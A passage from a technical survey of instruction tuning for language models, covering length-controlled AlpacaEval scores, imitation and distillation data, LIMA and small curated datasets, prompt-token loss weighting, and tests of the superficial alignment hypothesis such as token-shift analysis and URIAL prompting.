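| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |
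| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 / 4.5 | 2.6 / 5.9 | 2.9 / 6.8 |

The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral, a larger open-weight model from Mistral AI, but only partly for others. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points when asked for detail instead of brevity, compared with 15 before the correction. Some of the remaining gap may be a real difference in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reported a similar result for a tuned version of Llama 3 8B, whose length-controlled win rate varied between 23 and 29 percent depending on the requested length.

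Controlling for length moved proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, up the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained 20 places. Open models that had gone through RLHF fell the most. Dubois and colleagues considered this consistent with the suspicion that open models had exploited the length bias, whether or not their developers intended it.

The corrected scores also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value was 0.07, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not conclusive.

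Agreement with Arena cannot show that the judge has stopped rewarding style, because Arena voters may reward style too. Dubois and colleagues conceded that people on the internet may pay more attention to surface features than to factual accuracy. Their correction adjusts only for length. AlpacaEval randomises the order of the answers, but a confident tone or a neat list can still win a comparison, and GPT-4 has no reference answer to check facts against. The correction would not change the score of an imitation model that writes fluent errors at the same length as the baseline.

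### More varied data and explanations

The conclusion that imitation passes on style but not ability drew objections almost at once. Wang and colleagues, who wrote at about the same time as the Berkeley team, agreed that open models were well behind ChatGPT but thought imitation data could bring significant gains if it covered a wide enough range of skills. In their tests, training on ShareGPT nearly doubled LLaMA 13B's GSM8K score and raised the 65B model's scores by 9 points on GSM8K and 9.3 on HumanEval.

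These gains seem to conflict with the Berkeley results, since both teams tuned the same base model on ShareGPT data. On MMLU, most of the difference comes from the prompts. Wang and colleagues gave the model no examples and measured a rise from 42.3 to 49.3 after tuning. Meta had measured 46.9 for the same untuned model with five examples in the prompt, so adding examples produces about two thirds of that gain without any tuning. The Berkeley team used five examples throughout, which left less room for tuning to improve the score.

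The difference on GSM8K might come from the training. It can't come from the prompts, because both teams included worked examples. Wang and colleagues made two passes over 169,000 examples, while Gudibande and colleagues made one pass over about 87,000. Gudibande and colleagues also reported a learning rate of 0.002, which is 80 times the peak rate used for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025). Such a high rate can overwrite what a base model has learned, so if the figure is not a misprint, it may have made imitation look worse than it is.

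Microsoft researchers replied more directly in June 2023 with Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model. They argued that earlier imitation models had learned too little because ChatGPT's ordinary answers contain little of the reasoning behind them. They therefore asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to respond to requests from the Flan collection and explain their answers step by step, then trained Orca on the explanations. They reported that Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on BBH, while Vicuna scored far lower.

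Orca's developers used millions of examples as well as explanations, so the effect of the explanations can't be separated from that of the dataset's size. OpenOrca, a public reproduction of the data, has 4.2 million examples by Ma and colleagues' count, more than 40 times as many as ShareGPT-Mix. The Berkeley team had written that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and more diverse dataset, so Orca partly confirms their view. But it is evidence against the stronger reading of their paper, that imitation can improve only the style of a model's answers.

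### Distilling reasoning in 2025

Much stronger evidence against that reading came from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Other developers trained smaller models on its working, a practice usually called distillation. Distillation uses the same masked next-token prediction as Vicuna's training, but the responses contain the steps of a solution, including checks and changes of direction.

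According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a report on a family of Nvidia models, supervised training on a strong teacher's answers brought the largest model close to R1's performance. In preliminary tests on the smaller models, distillation worked better than reinforcement learning. In 2023, by contrast, the Berkeley team had listed problem solving among the abilities that imitation does not improve.

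Whether a teacher model writes out its reasoning seems to matter more than its size. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) compared teachers that do with teachers that don't. On the mathematics tests Minerva and AMC, students of a 32-billion-parameter teacher that did not write out its reasoning did 2 and 6 percent worse than their teacher. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning teacher, performance improved by 76 and 91 percent.

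Distilled models copy style too. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) counted words in answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The distilled model used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions about as often as R1 did. This style can help because each new token depends on the earlier ones, so a habit of writing "wait" and checking the last step can change the final answer. Ending with a summary paragraph doesn't have this effect, because the model has already given its answer.

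It is less clear whether a student can surpass its teacher. The Nvidia team's largest model overtook R1 only after reinforcement learning, and the team concluded that distillation sets an upper limit on the student's ability. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes the same claim about imitation in general. Students trained by small reasoning models are a counterexample, at least when they start out more capable than their teachers. The teacher's reasoning may mainly show such a student how to use abilities it already has.

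### What remains of the 2023 conclusion

Training on a stronger model's ordinary answers still has roughly the limits the Berkeley team described. Ma and colleagues took about 454,000 requests people had made to chatbots in 2023, had Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B write new answers, and tuned newer base models on them. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.82 after training on the answers from Llama 3.1 405B, which itself scored 8.33. It scored 4.15 after training on the best of the original 2023 answers to the same kind of requests. The students improved most in writing, programming and extracting information, but had trouble acquiring the teacher's reasoning, and Ma and colleagues concluded that imitating a stronger model's responses "can be insufficient" to give a weaker one reasoning abilities.

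MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so the differences between categories are uncertain, and GPT-4 may give higher grades for style. The result is compatible with the success of distillation from R1, because Ma and colleagues used ordinary chat models as teachers, and their answers contain far less working than a reasoning model's.

Their experiments in Japanese support the Berkeley team's view of factual knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B learned to follow Japanese instructions from tuning alone, but it did poorly on questions about Japanese history and customs. A version first pretrained further on Japanese text did better. Neither this study nor the work on reasoning suggests that a modest amount of imitation data can supply broad knowledge that the base model lacks.

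For problem solving, the 2023 conclusion was too broad. Gudibande and colleagues had themselves found that imitation works when the data focuses on the skill being tested, as reasoning traces do for problem solving. Their emphasis on the base model has held up better. *Beyond Templates* (2025) argues that training on expert solutions often fails when the student model isn't capable enough to reproduce the steps. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, a model with 2 billion parameters struggled to learn from solutions written in a format too difficult for it.

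## How many examples, which examples, and which tokens count in the loss

Most developers in 2023 tuned their models on tens of thousands of examples or more. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that tuning teaches mainly the format and style of answers. If that is true, a small set of good examples should be enough.

### The thousand examples

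| Source | Examples | Mean prompt (tokens) | Mean answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 |

The researchers wanted varied requests but answers in one consistent style. They took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the top answer if readers had scored it at least 10. Software then discarded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or referred to other answers. The researchers picked the Reddit stories by hand, because the most popular replies on Reddit tend to be jokes. Many of the answers they wrote themselves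 begin by acknowledging the question, which had improved the model in early experiments. Thirteen of the prompts they wrote were harmful requests.

Answers in the whole LIMA set average about 685 tokens, compared with 65 in Alpaca. So although Alpaca has 52 times as many examples, it has only about five times as many answer tokens. Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA 65B for 15 epochs (passes over the data) and used a version saved between the 5th and the 10th. By then the model had trained on about as many answer tokens as one or two passes over Alpaca would have supplied, so the smaller dataset didn't reduce training much, though it greatly reduced the data collection needed.

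### Ratings against other assistants

Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 300 prompts, 230 of which they wrote themselves. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another model's and chose the better one, or marked neither as significantly better. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA 65B model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

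These percentages include ties. In the other 57 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, the raters preferred GPT-4's answer. When GPT-4 was the judge, the results followed a similar pattern, and it rated LIMA's answer above its own 19 percent of the time.

The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated 25 as excellent and 6 as failures, and judged that the other 19 met the prompt's requirements. Most of these prompts had a related example in the training data, such as another request for advice. On 20 prompts of unfamiliar kinds, 9 answers were excellent and 4 failed, so LIMA did not depend much on having seen the same kind of request.

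All of this evidence comes from ratings of open-ended answers. Zhou and colleagues reported no scores on tests such as MMLU or GSM8K, and crowd workers can miss errors in fluent text, as the Berkeley experiment on imitation suggested. The ratings therefore can't establish whether LIMA could answer factual questions as well as Bard or solve the same problems.

The test prompts may also have favoured LIMA. Different groups of researchers wrote the training and test prompts, but *LIMA* acknowledges in a footnote that there was "significant contact between the groups" beforehand, which left shared assumptions in the data. Strangers' requests would probably have differed more from the training set.

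Another weakness is that the researchers chose LIMA's checkpoint (a saved version of the model) by hand. As training went on, LIMA became worse at predicting held-out answers from Stack Exchange, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but ChatGPT's grades for LIMA's own answers kept rising. This left the researchers with no automatic measure to rely on, so they used 50 development prompts to make the choice. These were separate from the test prompts, so the ratings are still a fair test of that one model, but another team following the recipe would have no fixed rule for when to stop training.

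Later experiments supplied some of the missing benchmarks. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's thousand examples and tested it on 18 academic tasks. The tuned model averaged 48.8, only slightly below the untuned model's 49.3. On AlpacaEval it won 33 percent of comparisons with text-davinci-003, while Meta's Llama 2-Chat at the same size won 79 percent. The GPT-4 judge's bias towards long answers may account for part of that gap. Even so, at 7 billion parameters, tuning on LIMA's data did not come close to replacing Meta's full training.

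### Variety, quality and quantity

To find out which features of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues tuned LLaMA 7B on different datasets. Most had 2,000 examples, because training a model of this size on 1,000 was less stable. Each tuned model generated five answers to every test prompt, and ChatGPT graded their helpfulness from 1 to 6.

- Variety: Stack Exchange questions gave significantly better results than wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something.
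- Quality: filtered Stack Exchange answers gave a score 0.5 points higher than unfiltered ones.
- Quantity: training on up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement.

The sources in the first comparison differ in more than variety. Answers from wikiHow are more than three times as long as those from Stack Exchange and are laid out differently, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that other differences between the sites could have affected the result.

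The half-point gain from filtering is also partly due to style. The filter removed short and first-person answers as well as poorly rated ones. ChatGPT's grading instructions reserved the top grade for answers that were easy to follow because they used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model could therefore have scored higher by learning a tidier layout, without giving better information.

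The result for quantity applies to adding more examples of the same kind. All the examples came from Stack Exchange and passed the same filter, so the larger sets contained few new types of request. By contrast, in the comparison of twelve datasets on LLaMA 13B, a mixture of seven quite different sources had the best average. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the variety of prompts matters more than their number.

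"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" shows how much a few examples of a missing type can help. None of the original 1,000 training examples had more than one turn. Within three exchanges, LIMA had failed to follow the user's request in six of ten live conversations. The researchers then added 30 conversations, writing 10 and adapting 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, and retrained the model from the base version.

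| Result in ten conversations | 1,000 examples | 1,030 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent replies | 45.2% | 76.1% |
| Failed replies | 15 of 42 | 1 of 46 |

The sample is small, and the researchers judged the replies themselves, but the drop in failures is large. The model also got better at structured documents after they added six examples with formatting requirements, such as a product page with named sections. It could then write a marketing plan with the requested headings, though no training example contained a marketing plan.

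### LIMIT and the two ways of scoring

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) tested the small-data claim with both benchmarks and a model judge. They worked at MosaicML, which developed MPT, and compared LIMA's data with the much larger sets MosaicML had used for its own Instruct models. They tuned MPT-7B on Instruct-v1, which has 59,300 examples drawn from Dolly and Anthropic's dialogues. For MPT-30B they used Instruct-v3, which has 56,200 examples and adds mathematics problems and many questions about long passages.

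The benchmark score combined 34 tests of knowledge, reasoning, language and reading. Because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions, the team rescaled each accuracy a to (a − c) / (1 − c), where c is the accuracy expected from guessing. A model that answers 30 percent of four-choice questions correctly gets (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.067.

Tuning on LIMA's data raised the average benchmark scores of MPT-7B and MPT-30B, but tuning on the Instruct data raised them more. MPT-7B reached the same average with a random 5,000 examples from Instruct-v1 as with the full set, and MPT-30B did so with a random 1,000 from Instruct-v3, so the size of the Instruct sets did not explain the difference. Jha and colleagues concluded that the Instruct data helped more because its types of task resembled those in the benchmarks.

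GPT-4 ranked the models differently. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answer to the answer from the LIMA-tuned model of the same size, on LIMA's 300 test prompts.

| Tuning data | Base model | Preferred to the LIMA-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples from Instruct-v1 | MPT-7B | 40.9% |
| All of Instruct-v1 | MPT-7B | 45.3% |
| LIMA and 5,000 from Instruct-v1 | MPT-7B | 65.1% |
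| 1,000 examples from Instruct-v3 | MPT-30B | 20.5% |
| All of Instruct-v3 | MPT-30B | 39.3% |
| LIMA and 1,000 from Instruct-v3 | MPT-30B | 46.7% |

LIMA's data beat Instruct data alone in every comparison. The combined sets did well on both kinds of test, with benchmark averages close to those from the full Instruct data. The team took this as evidence that a small dataset is enough if it includes examples that resemble each kind of test.

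The team's broader conclusion, that a training set's composition matters and its size does not, fits the benchmark scores better than GPT-4's preferences as a judge. The MPT-30B model trained on the full Instruct-v3 set won almost twice as many comparisons as the one trained on the random 1,000 examples, although their benchmark scores were equal. The additional examples evidently changed the answers in a way that affected GPT-4's judgments.

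LIMA-tuned models wrote longer answers with more bullet points, and the team did not check how much this affected GPT-4's choices. GPT-4 also preferred the LIMA-tuned models on 300 prompts from Instruct-v3's own test set, so the choice of prompts was only part of the explanation at most. The team trained each model only once, so the smaller differences, such as the one between 40.9 and 45.3 percent, could be due to chance.

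### Choosing examples by score or by length

Zhou and colleagues named the effort of curating data by hand as the main limitation of their approach. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) instead had ChatGPT grade the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 answers from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. Training LLaMA 7B on these took 14 minutes, compared with 80 for the full dataset.

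According to GPT-4, the model tuned on the selected examples gave better answers than the one tuned on all of Alpaca, on four sets of test prompts and at both the 7B and 13B sizes. Three people also compared the 13B models on 160 prompts. They preferred the model tuned on the selected examples in 63 cases, the other model in 33, and neither in 64.

A model trained on 9,000 random examples did worse than one trained on the 9,000 selected examples, so the gain did not come simply from using less data. Training on 9,000 selected examples worked better than training on 3,000 or 6,000, but about 6,000 were enough to match the full dataset they were selected from.

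Selection raised benchmark scores on BBH, HumanEval and DROP, a reading test, by less than one point at both model sizes. It lowered MMLU from 40.9 to 38.8 at 7B and from 47.9 to 46.1 at 13B. As with LIMA's data on MPT, examples that improved the judged answers helped less on a test of knowledge.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, used a simpler rule than ChatGPT's grades and chose the 1,000 examples with the longest answers. When they tuned Llama 2 7B on the longest answers in Alpaca, GPT-4 preferred the result to a LIMA-tuned model in 46.3 percent of comparisons and preferred the LIMA-tuned model in 28.3 percent. Their model also beat one trained on all of Alpaca and one trained on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had graded highest. The rule also worked on Mistral 7B, but LIMA's data worked better on Llama 2 13B.

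ChatGPT had given most of these long answers only 3.5 out of 5, so Chen and colleagues' filter would have removed them. Training on either of these nearly opposite selections from Alpaca worked better than training on the whole dataset, which is hard to explain with a single scale of example quality. Zhao and colleagues suggested that long answers contain more to learn from and are harder to memorise.

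A judge's preference for length could also explain these results, and the team tested this in several ways. Their model's answers were about as long as the LIMA-tuned model's, so length alone can't explain that win. They were longer than those of the models trained on all of Alpaca or on its top-graded examples, so length could still explain those results. Google's PaLM 2, a second judge, also preferred the model trained on long answers. Human judges, told to disregard length, preferred it to the model trained on all of Alpaca in 71 percent of 425 comparisons. On benchmarks of reasoning and factual knowledge, it did about as well as, or better than, the models tuned on LIMA's data or the top-graded examples.

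The team then had GPT-3.5 Turbo criticise and rewrite the 1,000 long answers for style, structure and detail. Averaged over the three base models, models trained on the rewritten set won 59.9 percent of comparisons with those trained on LIMA's data and lost 20.2 percent. The set now outperformed LIMA's on Llama 2 13B as well.

### Loss on the prompt

Developers must also decide which tokens of each example the model should learn to predict. The usual mask counts only the response. A more general loss gives the prompt a weight $\lambda_p$ and the response a weight $\lambda_r$:

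$$L = -\lambda_p \sum_{j \in P} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j}) \;-\; \lambda_r \sum_{j \in R} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

P and R are the positions of the prompt and response tokens. The usual mask sets $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$, and setting both to 1 gives the pretraining loss. In the earlier masked-loss example, the response tokens added 2.30 and the prompt tokens would have added 4.72. With a prompt weight of 0.1, the total is 2.30 + 0.47, or 2.77.

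The effect of masking the prompts depends on the dataset. Answers make up about 83 percent of the tokens in ShareGPT but only 8 percent in Flan V2, so with the mask, very few of the tokens in Flan V2 count in the loss.

Shi and colleagues removed the loss mask from everything except the chat template's fixed markers and compared the results on Llama 2 7B. The LESS method picks examples from Flan V2 and Dolly to suit a particular benchmark.

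| Tuning data | Examples | Academic average, masked | Academic average, unmasked | AlpacaEval, masked | AlpacaEval, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, selected by ChatGPT | 5,305 | 45.3 | 47.5 | 16.3 | 19.5 |
| Dolly, selected by ChatGPT | 2,996 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| LESS for TyDiQA | 13,533 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| LESS for MMLU | 13,533 | 47.2 | 47.8 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| LESS for BBH | 13,533 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 36.2 | 44.2 |
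| LIMA | 1,030 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 33.1 | 32.9 |

Including prompt tokens in the loss helped most when prompts were long and answers short, or when there were few examples. LIMA's dataset is tiny, but its answers are long, and it gained little. The gains on academic benchmarks mostly recovered performance lost in tuning, since only the LIMA model trained with prompt tokens in the loss scored above the untuned model's 49.3.

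Shi and colleagues attributed the benefit to less overfitting. When they trained on LIMA's data without the mask, the model predicted the training answers slightly worse (a loss of 1.45 instead of 1.37) but predicted answers from another dataset better (1.17 instead of 1.32). They presented the method as useful under these conditions, not as a general replacement for the mask.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested ten weights between 0 and 1 for prompt tokens in the loss, using the 7B versions of LLaMA and Llama 2. OpenAI's tuning service offered this setting, with a default of 0.01, until January 2024. The researchers trained on two versions of Alpaca whose answers were longer than the prompts. They made a third version with short answers by reversing many examples, so that the model had to predict the request from the answer.

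They found a statistically significant effect only for the version with short answers, not for the two with long answers, where they could not fit a satisfactory curve. For the short-answer version, a fitted curve put the best overall prompt weight at about 0.24, but the best value depended on the test. Small weights worked best on multiple-choice tests and short answers, with gains of less than 2 points. Weights near 1 worked best when a model judge scored long answers, with a gain of about 20 points. With no weight on the prompt, the model had memorised most of its short training answers. Each setting had only one training run.

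Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied the weights of both prompt and response tokens in the loss. They used five newer models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and three datasets: LIMA, a cleaned version of Alpaca, and 150,000 examples from the Tülu 2 mixture. They tested 35 pairs of weights for each combination of model and dataset, training 525 models in total. In all 15 combinations, the best pair beat the usual loss, by an average of 6.55 percent. They recommended a prompt weight between 0 and 0.5 and a response weight between 0.5 and 1.

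The average gain overstates what a developer could expect. The researchers picked the best of 35 settings using the same test scores they then reported, so some of the gain is luck. The gains were also uneven, with six combinations improving by more than 10 percent and the other nine by less than 5 percent. The largest gain was for Mistral 7B on cleaned Alpaca, where the average score rose from 53.2 to 64.0.

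Some of the gains did not come from training on the prompt. For Mistral 7B on Tülu 2, the best setting gave the prompt no weight and reduced the weight of the response. This multiplies the usual loss by a constant, so the 1.6 percent gain can only have come from the strength of the training updates or from chance. On individual benchmarks, a prompt weight of zero was best in 32 of 75 cases. Only 5 of the 35 settings had a prompt weight of zero, so this was about three times as often as expected if all settings were equally good.

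The study also conflicts with the 2024 papers on when prompt loss helps. Its best prompt weights were higher for datasets with long answers relative to their prompts, whereas both earlier teams saw the benefit mainly with short answers. But the study's correlation comes from three datasets, which also differ in size and source. The earlier finding has better support because Huerta-Enochian and Ko changed the relative length of the answers while keeping most of the text the same. They also saw a similar pattern when they reversed examples from two other datasets.

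In one of the 2025 results, training on Tülu 2's prompts alone, with no loss on the responses, improved the base models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. This is harder to explain by selection. Models can apparently benefit from learning to predict requests, even without being trained to answer them.

### Small reasoning datasets

In early 2025, two teams applied LIMA's approach to mathematics, which most researchers had assumed needed far more data. *LIMO* (2025) reported 57.1 percent on the AIME competition and 94.8 percent on MATH after training on 817 examples with detailed solutions. Models trained on 100 times as much data scored far lower.

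In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 questions for difficulty, variety and quality, and paired each with a long chain of reasoning. The reasoning came from a Google Gemini model, so this was imitation data. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version, s1.1, used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 instead.

The s1 model scored 50 percent on the 2024 AIME problems. The team then made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which often led it to check and correct its work. This raised the score to 57 percent, or about two more correct answers on the 30-problem test.

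These studies fill a gap in the evidence from *LIMA* because they use competition problems, whose answers are right or wrong regardless of style. They show that a small dataset can greatly improve measured problem solving, at least in a model that is well prepared for it. *LIMO*'s hypothesis applies only to models that already have extensive mathematical knowledge from pretraining.

The s1 team tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which builds on the s1 work, takes the result to show that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights". The experiment can't establish this, because some of the ability may have come from Alibaba's tuning. The thousand s1 examples were added to that earlier tuning, whereas LIMA's model was tuned on its thousand examples alone.

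## Whether tuning adds ability or only style

LIMA's high ratings after tuning on 1,000 examples are only indirect evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because a small dataset could still change more than a model's style. Later studies tested the hypothesis more directly by comparing base models with their tuned versions.

### What the hypothesis claims

Zhou and colleagues argue that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, while tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can continue many kinds of document, and tuning makes it favour helpful replies.

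The hypothesis combines several claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others:

- Knowledge: a model learns almost all its facts during pretraining.
- Ability: tuning does not enable a model to solve problems that it could not solve before.
- Format: tuning mainly changes the form of the answers, such as their tone and layout.

Whether tuning adds ability depends on what "ability" means. A base model may solve a mathematics problem when the prompt contains worked examples but fail when a user simply asks the question. If a model has an ability whenever some prompt produces the right answer, the base model already has this one, and tuning only makes it easier to use. Tuning does add the ability if having it means answering correctly when asked in the ordinary way. Much of the disagreement about the hypothesis comes from these two definitions.

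### Comparing two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the tokens on which a base model and its tuned version disagree. Their method works as follows:

1. The tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most likely next token.
2. At each position, the base model reads the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and ranks all possible next tokens by probability.
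3. The researchers look up the rank of the token that the tuned model chose. They call the position unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is 4 or worse.

Suppose a user asks which planet is the largest, and the tuned model answers "Great question! The largest planet is Jupiter." The ranks in this example are invented:

| Tuned model's token | Great | question | ! | The | largest | planet | is | Jupiter | . |
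|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in the base model | 60 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Seven of the nine tokens (78 percent) are unshifted, one is marginal and one is shifted. The base model would not have opened with "Great", but given "The largest planet is", it also ranks "Jupiter" first.

Lin and colleagues checked how the Llama 2 7B base model ranked the tokens that Llama 2-Chat 7B chose over 1,000 test questions. The base model ranked 77.7 percent of them first and 92.2 percent in its top three. The other 7.8 percent were shifted, meaning that they ranked below the top three. Lin and colleagues also compared Llama 2 with a version of Vicuna, and Mistral 7B with its Instruct version. They reported a shifted share of 5 to 7 percent for all three pairs, slightly less than the 7.8 percent calculated from the Llama 2-Chat figures.

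Most shifted tokens were stylistic or related to safety. "Thank" and "Here" open a polite answer or a list, "Remember" introduces a closing reminder, and "However", "cannot" and "sorry" often begin a warning or refusal. Words that carried facts mostly did not shift. The two models' choices differed most at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice had an average rank better than 5 among the base model's predictions.

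These results support the claims about knowledge and format, but they are weaker evidence about ability because the base model is given the tuned model's preceding words at every position. In the invented example, the base model ranks "Jupiter" first only after the tuned model has begun a sentence that needs a planet's name. On its own, the base model might have followed the question with another quiz question and never named Jupiter.

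The base and tuned models can therefore agree at most positions when compared one token at a time and still write very different answers, because after the first mismatch the base model would be continuing a different text. If the base model had a 77.7 percent chance of matching the tuned model at each position, independently of the others, it would match all of the first ten tokens only 8 percent of the time (0.777 to the tenth power). The figure is rough because neighbouring positions are not independent.

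Counting tokens also gives every position the same weight, although one token can decide whether an answer is right. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, give the example of a bakery bill that requires adding 204, 160 and 330. Llama 2-Chat writes the correct total, 694, but the base model, given the same preceding text, ranks 8 as the most likely first digit. The example lists 15 positions where the models' first choices differ, and most of them only affect how the answer is organised. If the base model ranked 6 second or third, Lin and colleagues' method would not count the 6 as a shifted position.

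### Retraining only the output layer

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of tuning consists of restyling. The layers of a language model turn the text so far into a vector, $h_t$, and the output layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W to give each possible next token a score. The researchers kept the rest of the base model fixed and trained only an addition to this matrix, ΔW, so that the base model's probabilities came as close as possible to the chat model's:

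$$\min_{\Delta W} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(P^{\text{chat}}_t \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}\left((W+\Delta W)\,h_t\right)\right)$$

Chen and colleagues call what a new output layer can learn "superficial knowledge". The layer can make the model prefer to start an answer with "To" rather than a heading mark, but it cannot change how the earlier layers combine the numbers in a sum.

The table gives GSM8K and TruthfulQA scores in percent. On the toxicity score, lower is better.

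| Version of Llama 2 | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B | Toxicity, 7B | Toxicity, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 6.6 | 34 | 23 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Base model tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8 | 11.4 | 42 | 51 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Base model with new output layer | 14.0 | 22.6 | 66 | 55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 23.0 | 32.4 | 68 | 71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The new output layer reproduced all of the chat model's improvement in toxicity and on a test with harmful requests. Averaged over the two model sizes, it recovered 58 percent of the gain in mathematics and 78 percent of the gain in truthfulness. The claim about format therefore holds very well for avoiding harmful text, but it doesn't explain all of the gain in mathematics from Meta's tuning.

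Even the gains in mathematics may partly reflect format. The base 7B model scored 3.7 percent on GSM8K in this test, but 16.0 percent when Mistral AI tested it by taking the most common of several answers. The model could evidently solve more of these problems than the lower score indicates.

Chen and colleagues also measured the differences by token position. The base and chat models' probabilities differed most in about the first ten tokens, and the new output layer removed nearly all of that difference. Later in the answer, the models differed less, but the new layer removed a smaller share of the difference, and more of what remained seems to come from how the chat model processes the text.

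### Prompting a base model instead of tuning it

If tuning mostly teaches style, a few examples in the prompt might do the same job. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, short for "untuned LLMs with restyled in-context alignment", which puts the same 1,011 tokens before every user's question. This text describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with sample answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective could get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers typically open by engaging with the question, give a numbered list where one is useful, and end with a summary. In the answer about torture, the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests an alternative.

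GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. ChatGPT graded the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests. The table gives the average scores.

| Base model | No examples | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

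With URIAL, two of the three base models scored higher than their developers' tuned versions. The style of the examples mattered a great deal. With ordinary examples that had plain, short answers, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18.

Scores clustered near the top of the scale, which made strong models hard to tell apart. Llama 2 70B with URIAL scored almost the same as ChatGPT (4.75) and GPT-4 (4.80), although Lin and colleagues found the open models clearly weaker in programming and mathematics. A model judge may also reward the features that the URIAL examples demonstrate. Lin and colleagues wrote that programming, mathematics and interactive agents may still require tuning.

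Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench and included newer models. The table lists the grades for opening questions and follow-ups separately.

| Base model | Question: URIAL | Question: tuned version | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
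| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

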